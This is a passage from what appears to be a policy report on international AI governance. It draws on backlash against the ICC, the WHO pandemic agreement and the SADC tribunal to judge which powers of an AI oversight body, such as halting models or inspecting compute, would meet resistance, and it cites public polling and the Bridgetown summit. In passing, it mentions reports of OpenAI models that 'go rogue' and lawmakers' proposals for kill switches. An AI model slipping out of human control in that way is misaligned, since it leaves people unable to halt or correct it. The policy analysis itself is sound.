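The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a less encouraging precedent. About 120 states belong to it, but the United States, China, Russia and India do not. The court can still prosecute their citizens for crimes committed in a country that accepts its jurisdiction. In March 2023 its judges issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from Ukraine.

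The ICC has no police and relies on its members to make arrests. When Putin, who was under an ICC arrest warrant, visited Mongolia, a member, in September 2024, the Mongolian government let him leave. The warrant had some effect, since he had stayed away from a summit in South Africa the year before. The UN Security Council can extend the court's reach by referring a situation to it, as it did with Darfur and Libya, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014.

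Outsiders can also pressure the court. The United States sanctioned ICC prosecutors and judges over investigations of American and Israeli conduct, and in 2025 the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative. An AI body that tested American models on American cloud services would be even more vulnerable to such pressure.

The Montreal Protocol's members restricted their own trade, which they had every right to do, and outsiders lost business. The International Criminal Court's members claimed authority over the citizens of states that had refused to join, and those states lost little by staying out. A coalition on AI would probably do better to control what enters its own markets, as the Montreal Protocol's members did, than to try to license laboratories in California or Beijing.

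### What a coalition could do

Access to customers is probably the coalition's strongest source of leverage. Suppose an agreed safety test costs a developer 15, and access to each of 20 countries' markets is worth 2 to it. No single country could make the developer take the test, but eight together could, because their markets are worth 16. With only eight members, any one could undo the arrangement by admitting the model untested, so a larger group would be safer. The EU is already big enough to make such demands, and the Call's other signatories could join it by accepting the same tests.

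The coalition could not use this lever on a model that a company kept for its own research. It would also have to expect retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Members might also lose access to the best models, and their hospitals and businesses would notice the loss sooner than any gain in safety.

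Shared testing is easier. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore belong to the existing testing network, and their leaders all signed the Call, counting the European Commission's president as the EU's leader. Their institutes could test open models, including the many that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released. Their governments could make testers' access to closed models a condition of sale. President Macron of France, which did not sign the Call, has said governments must be able to audit AI models without depending on a few private companies.

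Governments could go a little further by agreeing to buy AI for ministries, schools and hospitals only if it had passed the common test. A developer that refused the test would lose some public contracts but could still sell to everyone else, so the dispute might stay manageable. The European Commission negotiated joint purchases of COVID-19 vaccines for all 27 EU countries, and buying AI services jointly could give small countries similar bargaining power. The effect would depend on how much of a developer's revenue came from the participating governments.

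Control over chip supply gives other states less leverage than it seems to. The Netherlands signed the Call and could in theory threaten to withhold ASML's machines. But those machines contain American components, including light sources made in San Diego, and the United States claims the right to control exports of foreign products that depend on its technology. The Dutch government has already restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. It could hardly impose similar restrictions on the United States, and Taiwan, which relies on American military support, is in an even weaker position to do so.

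### Would a club grow or fragment?

The case for starting with a small club is that each new member gives outsiders more reason to join. Suppose a country would lose 10 units by joining, and 0.5 units from each member's trade restrictions if it stayed out. It would want to join once the club had more than 20 members. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began with 16 members and now has about 40, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. A small group can also agree on stricter rules and test them before other countries have to decide.

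A country that would lose 100 by joining, but only 96 from other members' restrictions if it stayed out, would stay out even if all 192 other UN members had joined. The United States may be in roughly that position if it believes that common rules would end its lead. The Financial Action Task Force never had to overcome this problem because the United States was a founding member.

Critics of clubs also fear that rival groups will harden into separate systems. At the Council, Fu warned that exclusive groups could split technical standards and make systems incompatible. Guey and colleagues regard WAICO as a second pole in AI governance, and cite research on how dissatisfied states create new institutions to challenge existing ones. If a Western-led group and WAICO certified models by different methods, developers might pay for two sets of tests, or choose the easier set. But Cihon, Maas and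 Kemp, who compared centralised and fragmented AI governance, point out that separate bodies can experiment and adapt.

So far the groups overlap. Kazakhstan signed both the Call and WAICO's founding agreement, and Australia and Singapore signed the Call and belong to Pax Silica. Governments in two groups have a reason to keep the groups' rules compatible. For now, though, the overlap mostly suggests that none of these groups requires enough of its members to make them choose between groups.

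The Montreal Protocol also let members trade with a country outside the treaty if that country could show that it was following the rules. An AI coalition that wanted to grow could similarly admit any model that passed the common tests, whether or not its home government had joined. American and Chinese developers could then qualify one by one. Altman and Amodei have asked the Council for common ways of assessing frontier models, so they would find it hard to justify not going first.

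## Why do international bodies lose public and political support?

Governments and voters can turn against an international body long after states have created it. Political scientists call organised opposition "backlash" when it targets the body's authority, not just a single decision. For example, a government that loses a trade case engages in backlash if it tries to close the court, but not if it only complains about the ruling. Backlash is sometimes driven by voters and sometimes by a few presidents while most voters hardly notice.

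### Fair procedure and good results

Legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a body has the right to exercise its authority. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from a fair procedure such as an election, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from good results. Legislators who pass a bad law can still say that voters chose them and can replace them. International officials seldom can, so they rely mostly on results. For example, few people objected that the WHO's staff were unelected when it led the campaign that wiped out smallpox.

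Good results aren't enough to keep support for an international body when its decisions make some countries worse off. Suppose experts can choose between two policies for countries A, B and C. One gives each country a benefit of 2. The other gives A 6 and B 4 but leaves C worse off by 4. Both add up to 6, so the experts have no technical reason to prefer either. But C will ask what right they have to harm it for its neighbours' benefit, and they can't answer that with better research. Majone would therefore let independent experts make only the decisions that can benefit nearly everyone, and leave redistribution to elected politicians.

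In 2015, a technical formula and a valid vote failed to persuade European Union governments that thought they were losing from a plan to share out asylum seekers who had arrived in Greece and Italy. The European Commission proposed a formula based on each country's population, economy, unemployment and past asylum applications. Governments adopted a plan for 120,000 people by majority vote, over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 that the decision was lawful. Even so, Hungary and Poland took in nobody under the scheme, and the Czech Republic took in 12 people.

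### Four explanations for backlash

Michael Zürn argues in his 2018 book *A Theory of Global Governance* that international bodies attract opposition because they have gained authority. Few people outside foreign ministries cared about these bodies when they mostly helped governments coordinate. After the Cold War, many of them gained powers that affected life inside countries, but their officials still justified their work mainly by citing expertise. People who disliked the effects began to ask who had made the decisions and who benefited. Zürn also expects some groups to want these bodies to do more. At the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle, some demonstrators wanted to abolish the organization, while American trade unions wanted it to enforce labour standards, which would have given it more power.

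Hooghe and Marks put more weight on identity. In a 2009 article, *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, they describe how most voters left European policy to their leaders until about 1990, when it became an issue in elections and referendums. People who think of themselves as only French or only Dutch are more likely to oppose integration than those who also feel European, and economic interests explain less of the difference than identity does. That feeling becomes organised opposition only if parties, mostly on the populist right, mobilise it. Governments that fear losing a referendum then have less room to compromise with one another.

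Dellmuth and Tallberg think that most people know too little about international organisations to judge them unaided and so follow leaders they trust. They tested this in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, a survey experiment with almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants read that a government, a campaign group or the organisation itself had praised or criticised one of five organisations. Messages from governments and campaign groups changed people's confidence more than the organisations' own messages did, and criticism had more effect than praise, so an organisation's officials are poorly placed to defend it when it is attacked. Messages about procedure and messages about results had similar effects.

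The last explanation is that a government may attack a body simply because it has lost a case there or expects to lose one, whatever the public thinks. It may say it is defending its sovereignty, but it would not have objected if it had won.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing authority | Opposition, and demands for reform, rise after a body gains powers | Weak bodies attract as much opposition as strong ones |
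| Identity | People with a purely national identity object even when they gain | They accept a foreign ruling if they like the result |
| Elite messages | Opinion changes after trusted leaders speak, mostly among their supporters | Opinion turns before any leader takes up the issue |
| Constrained governments | The losing government attacks soon after a decision, whatever voters think | Governments with nothing at stake lead the attack |

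Several of these explanations can be true at once, since a president with a grievance may need an audience that already distrusts foreigners. One experiment comes close to separating people's reactions to a court being foreign from their reactions to the outcome of a case. In *Sovereignty, Substance, and Public Support for European Courts' Human Rights Rulings*, Madsen, Mayoral, Strezhnev and Voeten gave people in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom three invented cases about a foreigner facing extradition, a person fined for burning Korans, and a homeowner fighting eviction. The researchers varied who won and whether a European court disagreed with the national one.

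People cared a good deal about who won the case, but even nationalists hardly cared whether the European court had overruled their own judges. Many complaints about foreign judges may therefore be complaints about the verdict. The result covers only individual cases, though, and identity may matter more when people vote on giving up a currency or control of a border.

### Who leaves, and why

The fullest data on states leaving international organisations come from *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which covers 198 countries and 534 organisations and records 488 exits since 1914. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. The other 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. This averages between three and four withdrawals a year, or about two per country over the whole period, and the number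 has not been rising.

A state is more likely to withdraw from an international body when its preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members, and when it is losing power relative to them. A declining state has reason to press its demands while it still has some strength, whereas a rising one can wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawal is usually a form of bargaining. By some calculations, states carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave. For example, the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union in 2018, but stayed after winning lower postal costs, particularly compared with China's.

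That percentage probably depends on what counts as a threat. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi count more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and over 50 departures. This suggests that states carry out threats more often in regional organisations, although some states may have left without threatening to first.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal from intergovernmental organisations and populism or nationalism. Choi disputes this for nationalism in *Nationalism and withdrawals from intergovernmental organizations*, so the question remains open. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with more authority or tougher enforcement, which seems to contradict both Zürn and the idea that governments attack whatever constrains them.

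The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because counting withdrawals misses some of the most damaging kinds of backlash. A government can disable a body without leaving it, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Governments can also attack bodies they don't belong to.

### How southern African leaders closed their tribunal

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, set up a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. Individuals could sue a government there after trying its national courts. In 2007 Mike Campbell, a white farmer in Zimbabwe, asked the judges to stop the government from taking his land without compensation, and 77 other farmers joined him. The judges ruled in November 2008 that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers a hearing, discriminated against them by race and owed them fair compensation.

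Land seizures were central to President Robert Mugabe's rule, and his government refused to comply. The judges reported this to the bloc's presidents and prime ministers, who could have put pressure on Zimbabwe. Instead, the leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and did not renew the judges' terms. A legal review commissioned by SADC concluded that the tribunal had acted within its powers, but the leaders extended the suspension. In 2014 they adopted new rules that allowed only states to bring cases.

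Public opinion played little part in the decision to close the Southern African Development Community's tribunal to individuals. Lawyers' groups in the region campaigned to save the tribunal, and in 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by helping to close it to individuals. Other leaders had no stake in the dispute over Zimbabwean farms, but they could imagine their own citizens suing them. The episode is strong evidence that governments attack bodies that constrain them.

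Two other African courts survived similar attacks. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, by Alter, Gathii and Helfer, describes how Gambia tried to limit the powers of West Africa's regional court after the court upheld claims that Gambia's government had tortured journalists. The other members rejected the proposal. Kenya tried to abolish East Africa's court after an adverse ruling on how Kenya chose its members of a regional assembly. The court survived, but governments restructured and weakened it. The researchers attribute the different outcomes mainly to how effectively regional officials, campaign groups and regional parliaments organised in each court's defence.

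### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States objects to the power of the International Criminal Court (ICC) to prosecute citizens of countries that never joined. According to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026), the United States wants the court's jurisdiction to cover only members' own citizens. American opposition is old, but it grew after the court issued arrest warrants in 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant.

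President Trump authorised sanctions on International Criminal Court (ICC) officials in February 2025, and by October 2026 his government had imposed them on more than a dozen people. In August it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior lawyer (Massoud, 2026, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*). Three of the sanctioned judges are suing the American government to overturn the sanctions against them (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

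On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." American companies and individuals have six months to end their business with the court. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the State Department described a 180-day licence for essential services as time for the court's members to show progress on American concerns. The United States is therefore also offering to bargain, with a deadline of 7 April 2027.

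The court's members have stayed united so far. They moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because the sanctions would have kept some court officials from attending, according to the International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held* (2026). On 7 December all 125 approved a resolution creating a contact group of up to 11 countries to seek an end to the sanctions. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reports that the group cannot make decisions for the other members, and that the members did not adopt American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders.

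The court's members may still give some ground. Several diplomats told van den Berg privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute the sitting leaders of non-member states. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had all called for sitting heads of state to be exempt. Their governments disagree about a great deal, but none belongs to the court, and Putin is already wanted there. Their shared position again fits the idea that governments attack what might constrain them. Identity helps explain why Rubio presents the dispute as a defence of the American people, but not why the sanctions followed warrants against an ally.

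### Resistance to the WHO pandemic agreement

After COVID-19, WHO members began negotiating a treaty on preparing for pandemics. Opposition started before the treaty had given anyone any powers. Activists and politicians in several countries claimed it would let the WHO order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. Elon Musk warned in 2023 against ceding authority to the organisation, and the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that no country would cede any. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden not to support the agreement.

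The claims about lockdowns were false, and negotiators added a clause saying that the WHO could not order such measures. Dellmuth and Tallberg's findings help explain why the denials had so little effect, because they came from the WHO itself, which people distrusted after the pandemic. That distrust also made people more receptive to the critics. The constrained-government explanation fits less well here because the WHO had not ruled against anyone.

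Countries also disagreed over real gains and losses. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses, while richer countries wanted to protect their drug companies. Governments agreed that participating manufacturers should make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it free, but left the details to a later annex.

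Trump began withdrawing from the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and pulled American negotiators out of the talks on a pandemic agreement. Four months later the other members approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, after Slovakia insisted on a vote. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure may have made agreement easier by removing the member whose views differed most. That is plausible, but members had already been negotiating for three years. American membership ended on 22 January 2026, the date of the *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health and Human Services Kennedy* (2026).

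| | SADC Tribunal | International Criminal Court | WHO pandemic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A ruling against land seizures in Zimbabwe | Warrants for the leaders of an American ally | Talks on a new treaty after COVID-19 |
| Who led the attack | Zimbabwe's government, then other leaders | The American government | Activists and politicians, then the American government |
| Role of public opinion | Small | Secondary | Large |
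| Outcome | Leaders closed it to individuals | It still works, but faces sanctions in April 2027 | Members adopted it without the United States |

### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American departments to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The WHO is not among them because the United States was already withdrawing from it.

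The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives three main reasons for the US withdrawal from 66 international bodies: they threaten American sovereignty, waste taxpayers' money, or promote "globalist agendas" at odds with American priorities. Rubio also called them redundant and badly run, according to Health Policy Watch's *US pulls out of 66 multilateral bodies including key climate convention*. The withdrawal order does not say which reasons apply to which bodies.

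Disagreement over policy seems to explain the US withdrawals better than lost sovereignty does. Judging by their names, about a quarter of the 66 bodies deal with climate, the environment or clean energy. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports don't oblige any government to act. The 66 also include study groups on cotton and on lead and zinc. The United States is staying in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote, and in the UN, where it has a veto on the Security Council. This supports von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that authority alone does not drive states away, and suggests that a powerful government may be content with a strong body it can influence.

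The withdrawal is also smaller than the number suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of these are on the list. Many of the other bodies listed are funds, forums or coalitions, and a few, such as the UN University, have no member states. Some departures also take time. Withdrawal from the UN climate convention takes effect a year after written notice, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, so a government could still change its mind.

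These withdrawals fit the bargaining theory less well than the sanctions on the ICC do. The White House fact sheet lists no reform that would bring the United States back, and the government has kept withdrawing from other bodies. In September it left a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026)).

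A state can damage an international body as much by refusing to take part as by leaving. The UN Human Rights Council normally reviews every country's human rights record, but it cannot hold a review if the government sends nobody. In November the United States was set to become the first country to shun a review completely (Keaten, 2026, *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human Rights Council review*). Critics fear that other governments will copy it.

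### Which powers provoke backlash, and how often it succeeds

Governments seem much more likely to attack a body when its decisions single out a particular government or leader, especially over something that keeps that leader in power. The body's formal authority is a poor guide to this risk. The ruling on Zimbabwe's land seizures and the warrants against national leaders both fit this pattern, as does a central bank's refusal to cut interest rates when a president wants them lower.

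Governments also react strongly when they cannot keep sensitive cases away from a body. Individuals could take their governments to the SADC Tribunal, and ICC prosecutors can pursue the citizens of states that never consented to the court's jurisdiction. Shared decisions about who gains and who loses are also risky, because they leave the losing side with a lasting grievance that good results elsewhere do not remove. Powers that are easy to describe as foreign control, such as ordering a lockdown, can provoke opposition even if the body doesn't have them.

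These conclusions come mostly from bodies that governments attacked, so they may overstate how often such powers provoke attacks. Many courts rule against governments every year without anyone trying to close them. The West African court also shows that a body can issue the kind of ruling that provokes an attack and still keep its powers if it has active defenders.

Most international bodies survive when members withdraw. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) questions whether withdrawals generally end organisations, although the loss of a founding member raises the risk. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries followed within five years, but the agency still exists. About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation eventually return. The United States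 has left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. In 2016 Burundi, Gambia and South Africa all announced that they would quit the ICC, but only Burundi did.

An international body can survive without achieving much, though. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Julia Gray found that about 52 percent of the international economic organisations she studied were working properly and about 10 percent were effectively dead. She calls the remaining 38 percent zombies, which still hold meetings and employ staff but make little progress on the tasks that states gave them.

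## Which AI powers would provoke the strongest resistance?

No international body can yet search a data centre or order an AI developer to stop, so no government has had reason to attack one for doing so. Past attacks on courts and other bodies suggest that governments would start to resist when decisions single them out, keep putting them on the losing side or look like foreign control. The ratings below are inferences from these patterns in other fields.

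| Function | Likely objector | Likely objection | Expected resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | A government whose companies look bad in a report | The authors are biased | Low |
| Testing models | Developers and their host governments | Testers will leak secrets or publish unfair scores | Moderate |
| Incident warning | Whoever had the accident | Rivals will exploit the news | Low, unless the body can investigate |
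| Setting and enforcing standards | Developers, and countries with young AI industries | The rules favour established companies | Moderate, but high for speech and open models |
| Inspection | Armed forces and cloud companies | Inspectors are spies | High |
| Adjudication | The government that loses | Judges are inventing law | Low until the first big case |
| Licensing or halting | The host government and the model's users | Foreigners have switched off our tools | Highest |

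### Halting a model that people rely on

An order to halt a leading model would nearly always single out the American or Chinese government, because almost every such model belongs to a company from one of those countries. Users would lose the model the same day, but nobody would see any harm the order had prevented. When Washington made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026, the argument was about whether they were dangerous. If an international body had given the same order, many American politicians would probably have argued about its right to do so instead. Delaying a model's release should cause less anger, because nobody depends on the model yet.

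Politicians want their own governments to have the power to halt AI. In July, American lawmakers proposed letting the US government quickly order dangerous AI tools switched off, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, also wants a "kill switch" so that her country could cut off a foreign model in an emergency. A switch like hers works only within one country, so every government could have one without pooling any power.

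### Inspecting military and commercial computing

Armed forces would be the first to object to inspections, and they would have a good argument, since the CIA reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to contact plotters. An agreement that left out military sites would avoid that objection. Cloud companies would still object, and so would their customers, whose data may be stored on the machines that inspectors want to examine.

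The customers' objection could spread quickly among voters. Even if inspectors only wanted to count chips, an opponent could say that foreigners were getting near people's medical records. The WHO's denials did not end false claims about lockdowns, and an AI inspectorate's denials might be no more effective.

### Rules on speech and content

An AI safety body could unintentionally regulate speech, for example by setting a standard against manipulation or false information. Governments disagree deeply about both. China requires public chatbots to respect "core socialist values", whereas the American constitution protects most false and offensive speech. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor their users. It would presumably react at least as strongly to a global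 body that did the same.

States that agree on a principle may still apply it differently. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that every member of the G20 supports fairness in AI. The EU has interpreted fairness as requiring bans on some uses of facial recognition, while China has allowed systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. An AI agreement could avoid most of these disagreements by leaving content to national law. It would need an exception for information such as instructions for making biological weapons, which few governments would defend as free speech.

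### Limits on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The safety case for checking such models before release is strong because nobody can recall the copies. But this also makes the models valuable to countries that build no frontier models. A hospital that runs an open model can keep using it even if the US government orders an American company to cut off a service.

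Limits on open models could unite poorer countries in opposition with China, whose companies have released many of them. Companies that sell closed models, most of them American, would gain customers if open ones disappeared, and critics would see that as the real motive for the limits. The objection would be weaker if the limits applied only to the few most dangerous models and older ones stayed available.

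### What the public says about AI

Americans are worried about AI. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both parties' supporters chose "too quickly". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

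Few surveys ask about international control. For the best one, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

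Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, but only about 3 points more likely if it was international, which means the international version won roughly 51.5 percent of the time in a choice between two proposals. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace, and it came entirely from five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so international rules were least popular in the two countries whose consent matters most.

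Other American results look more encouraging. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. The question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and the options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose an operator picked one of the two partnerships.

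Public support could shift toward a multinational partnership or toward the US government, depending on whether politicians stress AI safety or Chinese leadership in AI. Sargent and colleagues estimate that someone who rated the importance of monitoring AI five points higher on a ten-point scale had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Someone five points more worried about Chinese leadership in AI had about twice the odds of choosing the US government, but was no more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

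A narrow ban has the highest support. Researchers at the University of Maryland showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Afterwards 74 percent were in favour, down from 81 percent in 2024, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. This is good evidence that Americans do not reject international enforcement on principle, although a weapons ban would not take away anything they use.

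### Why worry is not consent

Most of these questions do not mention a foreign regulator. Labow's respondents rated priorities for the US government. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet "independent safety standards" even if that slowed AI down, but the question did not specify who would write the standards. Someone could support these priorities and standards and still object to international inspectors.

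Support also weakens when the question mentions rivals. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. An international rule that slowed every country equally might avoid this objection, but only if people believed that China was complying.

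Trust depends on who is regulating. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, cited in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. A body dominated by Washington and Beijing would thus give the most influence to the two least trusted of these regulators. People in Southeast Asia are the most trusting of their own governments on AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so they may see less need for an outside body.

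Distrust of national politicians does not necessarily help an international body. In Labow's survey, 39 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well. A UN body would start with some goodwill, since 51 percent of Americans viewed the UN favourably and 29 percent unfavourably in YouGov's *International Institutions* (2026). But opinions of a body that doesn't exist yet are probably weakly held. If presidents or party leaders attacked it, many of their supporters would probably turn against it too.

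### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

Governments that host no frontier developers complain instead that others are making the rules without them. Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, with more than 250 participants, according to Xinhua. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to carry out the measures. He wants governments to develop it within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

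The call to give small states a voice came mainly from Mottley. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she said they often get no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. Guterres added that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never before taken part in a discussion of AI. When asked, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted the right to cut off a model to be a condition of its sale.

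The second demand was for testing capacity. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a model that passes an English test may still be dangerous in Bridgetown. Countries also need people to respond when something goes wrong. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

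Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country basic access to computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help pay for training and equipment, and a UN-supported network already has 27 centres in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

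### How safety rules could keep others behind

A safety body run by rich states could hold poorer ones back even if its founders meant well. Suppose every country needs a regulator that costs $5 million a year before it can import advanced chips. That cost would equal 0.1 percent of the AI industry's earnings in a country where the industry earns $5 billion, but 25 percent in a country where it earns $20 million, and the second country might give up on building its own models.

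India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars everyone else from having them. An AI agreement would invite the same complaint if it let the countries now leading in AI keep their most powerful models while others needed permission to train similar ones. Roberts and colleagues note that states have also refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions because they had no part in drafting them, and have called for a more representative UN process instead.

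The states at Bridgetown were open to safety rules, though. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. By then, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for mandatory testing, had been signed by 32 states, up from 20 in September. The Bridgetown states would object to a body that restricted them without giving them votes, expertise or computing power in return.

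### Could the companies end up in charge?

*Tech leaders to UN* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked the UN to regulate their technology. Their support gives a future regulator useful allies but also hurts its public image, because 74 percent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If those leaders help design the regulator, opponents can accuse them of writing rules to keep out competitors.

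Companies could influence an AI body without bribing anyone, because it would depend on them from its first day. They control access to closed models, hold much of the evidence and employ many of the best specialists. Roberts and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in technical standards, where lawmakers drafting the EU's AI Act left some questions of values to standards bodies. Companies have a large part in those bodies, although they have the least to gain from strict protections. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a forum that technology companies had helped set up, because it concluded that the forum had not changed its member companies' attitudes.

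Distrust of companies varies between countries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by governments, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. A body could still reduce the risk by relying on government funding and publishing its contacts with companies. It could also bar staff from taking industry jobs for some years after they leave, though that would make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

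### Declarations that promise protection

A body or agreement with too little power can also lose support. Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that governments have issued so many urgent but unenforceable statements on AI that each new one has less effect. He compares this to printing money without producing more goods. He thinks these statements can be worse than nothing, because people who feel protected put less pressure on governments to pass enforceable rules.

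Floridi accepts that some non-binding texts lead to binding law, as they did before the EU's privacy law and its AI Act. He suggests four signs that a text might do so:

- It has an expiry date or a scheduled review.
- It is meant to prepare for a binding agreement by a particular date.
- It gives specific tasks to named actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

The framework proposed at Bridgetown does poorly on this test so far. It has a target date, but Gill said in advance, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The summit's call to action asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more but doesn't give any of them a specific task. Independent oversight could eventually bring reporting duties, which would be the strongest reason to consider the framework more than a declaration.

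Floridi may be too pessimistic. A declaration can help governments agree on terms before they are ready for obligations, and he admits that evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely would disprove his argument. But his warning matters for backlash, because if governments announce that an international body is protecting people from AI and a serious accident follows, people will blame the body for not using powers it never had.

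### What the remedies would cost

Designers of an AI body could try to answer these objections in advance, but most available remedies reassure one group and also give another a reason to doubt that the rules will hold.

National implementation is the simplest answer to complaints about foreign control, because no foreign official gives orders to a company or enters a laboratory. Governments may, however, go easy on their own developers. Outside audits of the regulators would make enforcement somewhat more credible, but they would also revive some of the complaints about foreign control.

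Publishing the reasons for a decision can show that it was not arbitrary or a favour to a company. But a full explanation of why a model is dangerous might teach people how to misuse it, and a heavily redacted one would convince few critics. The body could publish a summary and let experts from several regions read the rest, though other governments would then have to trust those experts.

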